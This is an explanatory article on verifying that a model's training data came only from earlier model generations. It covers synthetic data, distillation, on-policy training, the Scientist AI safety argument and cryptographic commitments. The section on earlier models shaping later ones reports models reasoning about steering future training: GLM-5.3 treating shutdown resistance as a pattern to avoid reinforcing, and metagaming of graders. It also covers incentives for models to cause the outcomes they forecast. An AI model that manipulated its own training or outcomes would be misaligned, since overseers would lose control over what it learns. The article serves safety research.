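# Verifying that training data was built only from earlier model generations

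## What does it mean for training data to come only from earlier models?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from examples, and the examples a developer uses at every stage of training make up the model's training corpus. People wrote most of the text in the corpora of a few years ago, but language models write a good deal of the text in newer ones. Training data that an AI model wrote or substantially rewrote is usually called synthetic data.

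Some safety designs and audit schemes depend on the claim that every AI-written item in a model's corpus came from a model of an earlier generation, and none came from the model itself, a sibling of the same generation or a successor. Checking this ordering claim first requires several decisions about what it means. On its plainest reading, it is false for any model trained by the standard methods of 2026.

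### How AI-written text enters a corpus

The stages of training are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the data for every stage along with the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled text and academic papers. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and question answering, and the next stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model on long documents. In post-training, the model imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally attempts problems itself while training makes its successful attempts more likely (reinforcement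 learning). The ordering claim covers every stage, so vouching only for the pretraining data leaves out fine-tuning, which routinely uses answers written by other models.

Developers add much synthetic data on purpose. In one common method, rewriting, a developer gives a generator model a web page and an instruction such as "turn this into questions and answers", then trains on the result. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares instructions, generator models and source pages, and its best combination produced a 486-billion-token dataset. Commercial efforts are larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion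 tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, models wrote about two fifths of it.

Another deliberate route is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In the simplest form, the developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for instance, trained its model on reasoning traces, many of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In another form, the student also sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the words alone. Developers have good reason to keep producing data in these ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept its post-training algorithms unchanged for a model it released in September 2026 and put nearly all its effort into synthesized tasks and practice environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits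 these with essentially all of the improvement.

A developer that hasn't made or bought any synthetic data can still acquire some by accident, when a crawler copies pages that a model wrote. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but it acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. When it assembled the more than 32 trillion pretraining tokens for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company filtered out "batched auto-generated and templated content". That filter targets mass-produced pages, so it could well miss a single competent article written by a chatbot.

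### The claim, stated exactly

Give every model *M* a generation number *g*(*M*). For every item *d* in the corpus of *M*, list the models that wrote or edited any part of it. The ordering claim for *M* is then:

*g*(*m*) < *g*(*M*), for every item *d* in the corpus of *M* and every model *m* on the list for *d*.

An item that only people worked on has an empty list, so it passes automatically. The inequality is strict, so an item fails if its list includes a model with the same number as *M* or a later one.

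Suppose a developer has built model A (generation 1) and model B (generation 2) and is now training model C (generation 3) on five documents.

| Document | Models that wrote or edited it | Generations | All below 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article by a journalist | none | – | yes |
| Textbook chapter generated by A | A | 1 | yes |
| Person's web page, rephrased by B | B | 2 | yes |
| Mathematics answer drafted by A, corrected by B | A, B | 1, 2 | yes |
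| Forum answer drafted by A, polished by a test version of C | A, C | 1, 3 | no |

The claim holds for the first four documents but fails once the forum answer is included, even though A wrote most of that answer. Perhaps the developer let outside testers try an unfinished version of C, one of them posted the polished answer, and a crawler picked it up before training ended. Deleting the document would make the claim true again, but someone has to find it first. Because a single bad item refutes the claim, confirming it requires knowing where every item in a corpus of trillions of tokens came from. Whether a document passes also depends on which model is being trained. If the developer had trained B on these five documents, three of them would have failed.

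Theoretical work often assumes that synthetic training data comes from earlier models, though real development is less orderly. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a sequence of models in which each new dataset consists of the previous dataset, new text from the previous model and some material from an outside source. Every synthetic item therefore comes from an earlier model.

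### What counts as a generation

The generation number *g*(*M*) could be assigned to a checkpoint, a training run, a public release or a product name, and this choice can change whether the training data counts as coming only from earlier models.

Ordering models by product name can produce a contradiction, as it does with DeepSeek's models from the winter of 2024–25. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company used an internal version of its reasoning model R1 for the mathematics, code and logic examples in V3's fine-tuning data. The R1 that it released a month later was in turn trained on examples that V3 had refined. By product name, each model would have to come before the other. Numbering the checkpoints instead removes the contradiction, because the internal R1 came first, then the finished V3, then the released R1.

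Training relationships form a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that trained on its text. Generation numbers that satisfy the claim exist exactly when the graph has no loops, meaning no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Grouping several checkpoints under one name can create a loop that disappears when they are counted separately. If every checkpoint is counted separately, no developer's graph has loops, because training can only use text that already exists, and the weights that wrote the text existed before it did. An ordering claim about individual checkpoints is therefore true of every model ever trained and gives an auditor no information. The claim's content comes entirely from how checkpoints are grouped, so it means little unless the developer names the unit being counted.

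Product names are also a poor way to group models because version numbers don't always match the order of training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta that continued the pretraining of a small Llama 2 model on text rewritten by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model. If generations are defined by version number, the claim that the data came only from earlier models fails, because the teacher is the later model. If they are defined by training run, the claim holds for the rewritten text, because the teacher was complete before the student's new training began. The training run seems the most natural unit, but it needs a rule for inherited weights. DeepSeek started R1 from the weights of V3-Base, so R1's corpus has to include everything V3-Base trained on, including stray answers from OpenAI models.

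Developers do not share a numbering scheme. The "4.1" in GPT-4.1 and the "3" in Olmo 3 belong to different series, so models from different developers can be ordered only by calendar time. A strict rule would count *m* as earlier than *M* if the weights of *m* were final before the training of *M* began. Two models whose training overlapped would then have no order, and using text from one to train the other would count as a breach. Release dates are easier for outsiders to see, but a developer may finish a model months before releasing it. The relevant date is that of the model rather than the document, since an old model can still write new web pages.

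### Authorship and influence

Listing the models that wrote or edited each item requires deciding what counts as writing and editing. Some of R1's fine-tuning examples began as chains of reasoning produced by R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had V3 tidy up the reasoning and the summaries. Models clearly wrote such items, but ordinary human prose is harder to classify. If a novelist accepts one suggested word from a chatbot, a rule that counts every edit puts the chatbot on the list for the whole novel. A rule that counts only substantial rewriting needs a threshold, and any threshold lets some words from forbidden models through.

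Models also affect text that they never touch. A student reads a chatbot's explanation and writes an essay in her own words; a journalist reports on something a chatbot did. This gives the ordering claim a weaker and a stronger reading:

- On the weaker reading, about authorship, no model of the same or a later generation wrote or edited anything in the corpus.
- On the stronger reading, about causal influence, the corpus would have been the same if no model of the same or a later generation had ever produced any output.

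The student's essay passes the weaker test whichever chatbot she used, but it fails the stronger one if that chatbot was a sibling of the model in training. Pope was concerned with influence in an early post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He described a chain in which the first AI shapes the training of the second, and the second shapes the training of the third. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also depends on more than authorship. It requires that observations of the effects of a model's deployed predictions enter only the dataset of a later training run.

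AI companies also deliberately use models to judge or select training data, and a model can influence the data this way without writing any of it. To train the scoring model that rewarded R1 for helpful answers, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear. While developing V3, the company used V3's own votes on answers as feedback. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes an even closer connection between a model and its training data. Pretraining continues until the model stops improving. The developers then retrain a text generator, with rewards that favour passages the current checkpoint has yet to learn, and add the generator's new rewrites of the original documents to the training set. Whoever counts as the author of these rewrites, their content depends on the state of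 the model that trains on them.

A complete record of authorship could in principle settle the weaker claim, but it could not settle the stronger one for text that people wrote after the relevant models were in public use, because nobody records what a writer had been reading.

### On-policy training

On-policy training means training a model on outputs it produces during the same training run. Ordinary reinforcement learning works this way, so the claim that training data comes only from earlier models can hold only if each checkpoint counts as a separate model.

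DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on answers the model wrote itself, so the claim that training data comes only from earlier models, read literally, failed at the first step. At each step, DeepSeek took 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each. A program scored the answers, mainly on whether the final result was correct. Each answer's advantage was its score minus the average score of its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers.

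In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher supplies a correction at every token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as the standard recipe. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers trained twelve specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety, then merged them into one. The student wrote an answer to each question, and training moved its next-token probabilities throughout that answer towards those of one specialist. The specialists belong to the same generation as the student if a generation means a release, and to an earlier one if it means a training run. In both cases the student wrote all the answers, so a record of which model wrote the text would list only the student.

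Pretraining can now also use text written by the model being trained. Tan and colleagues cut documents into passages of 128 tokens and have a finished model judge several candidates for the next passage: the original text, a rewrite by an earlier model, and attempts by the model in training. A single training step can therefore combine human text, text from an earlier model, which the rule permits, and text from the model in training, which it forbids. The judge rates the model's own attempts best more often as training goes on.

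Some cases are borderline. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), finished Qwen3 models answered unlabelled questions, checked their own answers in three stages and then trained on those that passed. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 16.7 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems. The weights stay fixed while the model writes, so the fine-tuning could count as a new run on data from an earlier model, but by product name the model is training on itself. R1's pipeline is ambiguous in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that several parts of the pipeline rely heavily on synthetic data from previous stages of the same process. For one of these parts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a checkpoint near the end of reinforcement learning supplied about 800,000 fine-tuning samples.

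A usable ordering claim therefore needs an exception for samples that a model draws inside its own training run, but the exception should not cover outputs that the model releases. The developer chooses the questions for in-run samples, scores the answers and could log every one. Users can take released outputs anywhere, and the text can reappear months later on a scraped page with nothing to show who wrote it. The claim then becomes that, apart from samples that the model drew inside its own training run, every AI-written item in the corpus came from a model of an earlier generation.

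Five million self-written answers give a model ample opportunity to reinforce its own habits, so a safety design meant to rule out self-influence altogether cannot allow the exception for in-run samples. The line between in-run samples and released outputs is also not always clear. Pope pointed out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations with its users, which are released outputs even though they never left the company's servers. And if a model posts to the live internet during a training exercise, the in-run samples it posts become released outputs.

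## Why would anyone want this guarantee?

The best reason to train a model only on the output of earlier models is to remove any incentive for it to change the world it learns from. This restriction helps much less with two other worries people have, that AI-written data degrades models and that it passes hidden traits between them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts influence the events they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. A system that learns from how its published forecasts turn out can improve its record either by forecasting better or by publishing forecasts that make events easier to forecast.

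A little calculus separates the two. Suppose a model publishes a number *q*, the outcome is *y*, and training penalises the squared error (*q* − *y*)². Training changes the model in whatever direction lowers the penalty, so what matters is how the penalty responds to a small change in *q*:

2(*q* − *y*) − 2(*q* − *y*) · d*y*/d*q*

The first term rewards the model for moving its forecast towards the outcome. The second rewards it for moving the outcome towards the forecast, since d*y*/d*q* is how much the outcome moves when the forecast does. If *y* is an entry in a dataset that was complete before the model produced anything, d*y*/d*q* is zero and the second term disappears.

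Bengio and colleagues base much of their safety argument on removing that second kind of credit. The core of their proposed system, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions (the prior) and a fixed dataset. The work is a specification with a partly formal argument, and it describes some components, including the one that prepares the data, only as lists of requirements.

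Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or select a Predictor because of the actual, expected or desired consequences of people using its answers. This covers more than the dataset. A developer who releases two checkpoints and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often breaks the rule, even if neither checkpoint was ever trained on the results.

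The formal version divides the world's variables into past and future. The past contains the records in the dataset and everything that could have caused them. The future contains the Predictor's published answers, and the formal version covers only causal models in which those answers cannot cause any record in the dataset. This is the causal reading of the ordering claim, limited to one model's own answers. An essay by a sibling model would violate it only if the essay depended on the Predictor's answers. Banning all sibling output is therefore stricter than the argument needs, but it's a simple way to stop two models from training on each other's output, which would let each model influence its own training through the other.

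The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its answers. It treats publication as an intervention, so a user can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes a figure of 98%. If the bank then fails, the failure can enter only a larger dataset for a later training run.

Scientist AI learns from some text written during its own training. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor learns partly by assigning them probabilities. The argument only has to rule out influence on training that passes through the outside world, and these statements never reach the outside world.

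### What the argument buys

The safety result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would raise the probability of some specified harm by more than a set amount even behind a safety filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

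The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose filter would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors with a common cause could occur together vastly more often. The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training gets no signal from consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would show that *R* is not small, but failing to find them would not prove that it is.

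They also try to describe how a model with no preference between outcomes would answer. In one example, a counter moves left or right along a number line, with odds set by the published forecast. Within a certain range, whatever forecast the Predictor publishes comes true. If left and right were swapped throughout the future, a Predictor with no preference should give mirrored answers. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point, because the mirrored version would have to steer it to −5. It could still pull the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how symmetrical the possible futures are, and they say the lack of preference is hard to test from a model's behaviour alone. An outside auditor is left to check the narrower question of whether the dataset was really fixed, using dates and cryptographic commitments.

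### A bank run over two generations

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 98% chance if it is higher, because depositors panic. Two forecasts then come true by being published, 20% and 98%. Bengio and colleagues write this consistency condition as

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*))

where *x* is the background information, *y* is the statement that the bank fails, *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and do(*Q̃* = *q*) means that the system publishes *q*. A value is consistent if the Predictor would still endorse it after allowing for the effect of publishing it.

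The two forecasts are equally honest, but the 98% forecast scores better. An accurate forecast of 20% has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while an accurate forecast of 98% has one of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore cut its expected error by about seven eighths by causing the bank run. It would have this incentive even without any hostility to banks, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an unlikely one.

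Generation 1 trains on records that end before its first forecast. It can work out that both values are consistent, but none of those records depended on its own forecasts, so training never rewarded it for preferring the panic. The Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, chooses between the two values by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower probability of harm, and publishes 20%.

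Suppose a bug makes the Scaffold publish a 98% chance of failure for several banks, and they fail. Generation 2 then trains on an enlarged dataset. If the dataset includes the forecasts, with their dates and sources, alongside the failures, the new model can learn that alarming forecasts cause runs. If the forecasts are missing, the new model will learn that banks of this kind nearly always fail and infer that they were weak. It will then honestly forecast more failures, and some of those forecasts may come true because it made them. Generation 1 gained nothing, since its weights were final before the first bank failed, but its error still shaped what Generation 2 learned about banks, even though the training data was built only from earlier generations.

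The example also assumes that a model stops learning once people start using it, which may not remain true. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that two Google researchers presented in October 2026. The model takes in new information while in use, then moves it into its long-term weights during an offline "sleep" phase, when it also fine-tunes on examples it has generated itself. If such a model published bank forecasts during the day and trained on the news each night, its own effects on the world would enter its training within a single generation. A developer could call each sleep phase a new training run, but giving the model a new generation number would do little good if the weights carried over and the nightly training had repeatedly reinforced its disposition to cause panics.

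### Can an earlier model still shape a later one?

Keeping the dataset fixed removes the reward for steering within one run. It is harder to tell whether anything rewards steering across several runs, but an older experiment gives some reason for concern. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own future inputs. In its simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them slightly increases the expected error on that step but makes the other easier to predict on the next.

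Ordinary gradient training passed the test because each update considered only the current error. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but learners now often made the manipulative guess, because the loop copied those that had happened to make their own future easier. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. These toy environments were built to include an incentive to manipulate, so the results don't show how strong that incentive would be elsewhere.

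Companies also select among models in an outer loop around training. They keep the designs, data recipes and sometimes the weights of models that did well, and drop the others. If doing well includes how things turned out after release, models are being selected for their consequences, even when every model's data came from earlier models. Bengio and colleagues' rule forbids choosing among candidate Predictors this way, but it governs developers' decisions, so an auditor who had traced every document in the corpus would still not know whether the developer had obeyed it.

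Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that a learner that had made one copy easier would move on before it could benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. Ordering is similar in that the benefit of any manipulation goes to a successor, which helps somewhat, provided the earlier model's goals don't depend on how its successor turns out.

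That proviso has become harder to take for granted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. The two researchers, from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found this while reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests. The model considered that its outputs might become training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. A later commentary, *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), quotes a passage in which GLM-5.3 described resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced".

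In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. Their best guess is that the behavior developed from reward-seeking and "metagaming" (reasoning about how a task is set up or graded) during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has reported elaborate metagaming by the end of that stage in its own experiments.

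The finding comes from transcripts, so it shows only that a current model can have such thoughts unprompted, not that any GLM-5.3 output reached a later corpus or changed a later model in the intended direction. To influence a successor through public text, a model would have to get enough of its writing onto pages that a crawler copies and a filter keeps. Influence through the developer's own synthetic data is much easier, because the developer adds the text to the training data. An ordering rule allows that route whenever the model that wrote the text belongs to an earlier generation.

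A model may also try to influence its own training. N8 Programs describes a case where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 believed a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key listed it as correct. The model reasoned that training would penalise the honest answer relative to the expected one. Such text is an in-run sample, which a usable ordering claim has to exempt, so the claim does not cover the text through which a model can most directly influence its own updates.

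Some of the influence earlier models have on later ones doesn't pass through AI-written text. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence future models. Models also write the software that trains their successors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic warned in a 26 October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator that misaligned behaviour by models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. A perfect record of the training data would not reveal a fault in the code that processed it.

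### What the Predictor argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their analysis honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Their guarantee covers a single Predictor, and they leave open whether it still holds when several interact. A series of generations, each learning from a world that its predecessors have affected, looks like a case of several Predictors interacting, though spread out over time.

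They also set aside data selected adversarially to lead an honest learner to conclusions that cause harm. They think this would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. That is plausible if the attacker is a person trying to slip documents into a huge corpus, but less reassuring if an earlier model wrote or chose much of the corpus and has some interest in the result. The earlier model could then have chosen what the Predictor came to believe, even if the Predictor is honest, its dataset is fixed and every document is older than the training run.

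The design offers a partial defence against false statements planted by an earlier model. Before training, it converts each source into either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a record that a named source made some claim at some time. It then treats a planted statement as evidence that the model made it, and weighs it against other explanations of the data. This works better if the source label is right, so for this design, knowing which model wrote a text matters more than knowing that the model was an earlier one.

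### Does ordering prevent model collapse?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of other models over and over. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models did worse on real text and drifted into repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

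A bell curve is the easiest way to see why this happens. If you draw 100 numbers from one, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process from each new curve, the fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one, because a finite sample tends to miss some of the spread. After 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37% of the original, and after 500 it is under 1%. Rare events disappear first, because a model cannot learn from examples that its predecessor never produced.

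The drop in quality in the *Nature* experiment is no reason to want the ordering guarantee. Each model trained on text from the one before it, so the ordering claim was true at every step while quality fell. The damage came from throwing away the original data and not checking the replacement.

Later work addressed both. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. In linear regression, a simplified case they could solve exactly, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating it kept the error below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that filtering synthetic examples with even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse. A model can even improve by training on its own checked answers, as the Qwen3 models did in mathematics. A developer worried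 about collapse should therefore want to know how much human text remains in the corpus and how well the rest was checked. A provenance record should include both facts, since the developer can't infer them from the order of the models.

### Does it stop traits passing between models?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through seemingly unrelated data. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than it had before. Reading the data would not have revealed the preference, because the data contained only numbers.

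Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and traced the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the add-on's size, called its rank. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning at rank 32, and 10.3% after fine-tuning at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, removed the effect. So did small changes of context. The student had trained with Qwen's default instructions at the start of each prompt, and when the researchers left these out of the test, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%.

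These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but they don't rule it out. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested the same student with instructions that called it ChatGPT, the wolf figure reached 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, whose workings the company does not disclose. An animal preference is harmless, but it stands in for traits that would concern a developer much more.

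Requiring teachers to come from earlier generations protects against subliminal learning only incidentally. Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally transferred only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Sibling models often do, so banning them as teachers removes some of the likeliest sources. But successive generations can also share a base, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did, and if each training run counted as a generation, V3 would be a permitted teacher for R1. A rule aimed at subliminal learning would restrict teachers by ancestry and require developers to test each teacher for unwanted traits before using its output. Provenance records would help, since a developer can't test a teacher it doesn't know about. They could also help settle disputes about copying rivals' models, though those disputes depend on whose model wrote the data and hardly at all on when.

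### Why not exclude AI-written text altogether?

A corpus with no AI-written text would satisfy the ordering claim without anyone numbering the models. It would also remove any text that might carry a message from an earlier model to a later one. But developers would lose data they have found very useful. Older models can rephrase messy web pages, write practice problems and explain solutions in far greater quantities than people could.

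Scientist AI would probably need such help too. Its dataset has to present each source as an observation or an attributed claim. For example, a Flat Earth website's statement about gravity becomes a record that the site made that statement in a certain year. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion as automated but give no algorithm. An existing language model is the obvious tool, and if it substantially rewrote the sources, most of the resulting corpus would be synthetic data. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional conversion errors and recommend quality checks. A converter that regularly recorded a certain kind of claim as fact would be a more serious problem, and using an earlier model would not prevent it.

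Still, as a source of training data, an earlier model has practical advantages over one that is still being trained. Its weights are final, so a developer can test the exact model that will write the data. If it has been in public use for a while, many of its faults are already known.

The rule can exclude the newest models as teachers, though they are often the best ones. A company that trains a large model and a small one for the same release will usually want the small one to learn from the large one. The rule forbids this if a generation means a release, but allows it if a generation means a training run and the teacher is finished first. The looser definition still prevents a student from influencing its teacher, as the Predictor argument requires, so there seems little reason to adopt the stricter one.

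## Can dates and cryptographic commitments prove the order?

If a corpus was complete before a model produced its first output, the model cannot have written any of it. An auditor who can establish both dates doesn't need labels on individual documents or a way to recognise AI-written text. Cryptography makes it easy to prove when a corpus was complete, but proving when a model first produced text is much harder because developers have models that outsiders don't know about. The auditor must also check that the new model was trained only on that corpus.

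### Fixing a corpus without revealing it

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, its fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256-bit fingerprints. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a file by publishing its fingerprint while keeping the file secret. If the developer later shows an auditor a different file, the fingerprints won't match. If outsiders might guess the contents, the developer can add a secret random number to the file before hashing, so that they can't test their guesses against the published fingerprint.

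A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one document without obtaining the whole corpus, which would be necessary if the corpus were hashed as a single file. The developer hashes each document to produce a fingerprint, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. With eight documents, this takes three rounds. To show that document 3 belongs to the corpus, the developer supplies the document and three fingerprints: that of document 4, the one covering documents 1 and 2, and the one covering documents 5 to 8. The auditor recomputes the path up to the root and compares the result with the original root. For a corpus of ten billion documents, the proof needs 34 fingerprints, or about a kilobyte.

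Proving that a document is absent takes more work. If the developer sorts the documents by fingerprint and the auditor has confirmed the sorting, two neighbouring entries prove that no document in the set has a fingerprint between theirs. This rules out only exact copies, since changing one word of an article gives it a different fingerprint.

Proving the order also requires a date for each fingerprint. A timestamping service adds the time to a fingerprint and signs both, which proves that the data existed by then, provided the service is honest and has kept its signing key safe. A transparency log, a public list that can only grow, requires less trust. Its operator regularly publishes a signed Merkle root covering every entry so far. Anyone can ask for proof that today's list begins with all of yesterday's, so the operator can't backdate an entry without changing a root that other people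 have already saved. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, apply the idea to AI training. Before a run begins, the developer would publish

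*h* = *H*( *H*(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining values end to end. This one number fixes the model's design, its data and its starting point.

A commitment doesn't show who wrote the documents or whether the developer described them truthfully. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes the same limit for training logs. A chain of fingerprints shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but the record could have been false from the start. A developer could also log ten corpora and later reveal whichever was most convenient. To prevent this, each log entry has to name the training run it is for.

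### The argument from dates

The full argument for a new model *M* and some other model *m* runs as follows.

1. The fingerprint of *M*'s corpus entered a public log on a certain date, so every document in the corpus existed by then. This requires a sound hash function and a log that nobody has backdated.
2. Model *m* produced its first output after that date. This requires evidence about *m*'s history, which its developer may be the only one to have.
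3. No text exists before its author writes it, so *m* wrote nothing in the corpus. This follows from the two dates alone.
4. *M* trained on that corpus and nothing else. This requires a check on the training itself.

The argument works no matter who built *m*, and it also works when *m* is *M* itself. It also covers the stronger reading of the ordering claim, that *m* had no causal influence on the corpus. If *m* had produced nothing when the corpus was fixed, it cannot have influenced the people who wrote the corpus.

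Suppose a developer is training a model called Cedar. Ash is an older model, and Birch is a competitor's model. Here, a generation is a training run, and a model counts as earlier than Cedar if its weights were final before Cedar's training began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Ash is finished and goes on public release |
| 10 February 2026 | An unfinished version of Birch writes its first text, in private |
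| 1 March 2026 | Cedar's developer logs the root of its pretraining corpus |
| 8 March 2026 | Cedar's training begins |
| 20 May 2026 | Birch's weights are final |
| 1 June 2026 | Birch goes on public release |

Cedar wrote nothing in the corpus, because it didn't exist on 1 March. Ash may have written a great deal of it, which the rule allows. Birch could also have written some of it. Birch had been producing text for 19 days when the commitment was made, and a tester could have posted some of that text where a crawler found it. Its text would break the rule, because Birch's weights were not yet final on 8 March. An auditor who knew only release dates would miss this possibility, because Birch was released three months after the commitment.

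Cedar's developer could have avoided the problem by waiting. A forbidden model that wrote part of the corpus must have produced text before 1 March and still have been in training on 8 March. If the developer had held the corpus unchanged until 21 May, Birch would have been finished before Cedar's training began. Birch's text would still be in the corpus, but Birch could not have learned anything from Cedar. With a gap of a year, the only forbidden models left would be those whose training lasted more than a year, but the new model would start with year-old data.

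The example covers only pretraining. Cedar's developer will probably assemble fine-tuning data in the summer. By then Cedar's own checkpoints will have been producing text for months, so a root logged in July cannot rule out that Cedar wrote some of the data. On-policy data is even harder to commit to in advance, because the model hasn't written the answers yet. The developer can commit in advance to the questions, the scoring program and the random seed, then log each batch of answers before training on it. This would show that the answers existed before the update that used them, but the claim would still need its exception for in-run samples.

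### Showing that a model did not exist yet

A timestamp on a model's weights proves that the weights existed by a certain date, but they could already have existed a year earlier. When DeepSeek trained V3 partly on text from its unreleased R1, for example, outsiders could not have known that R1 was a possible source of the training data.

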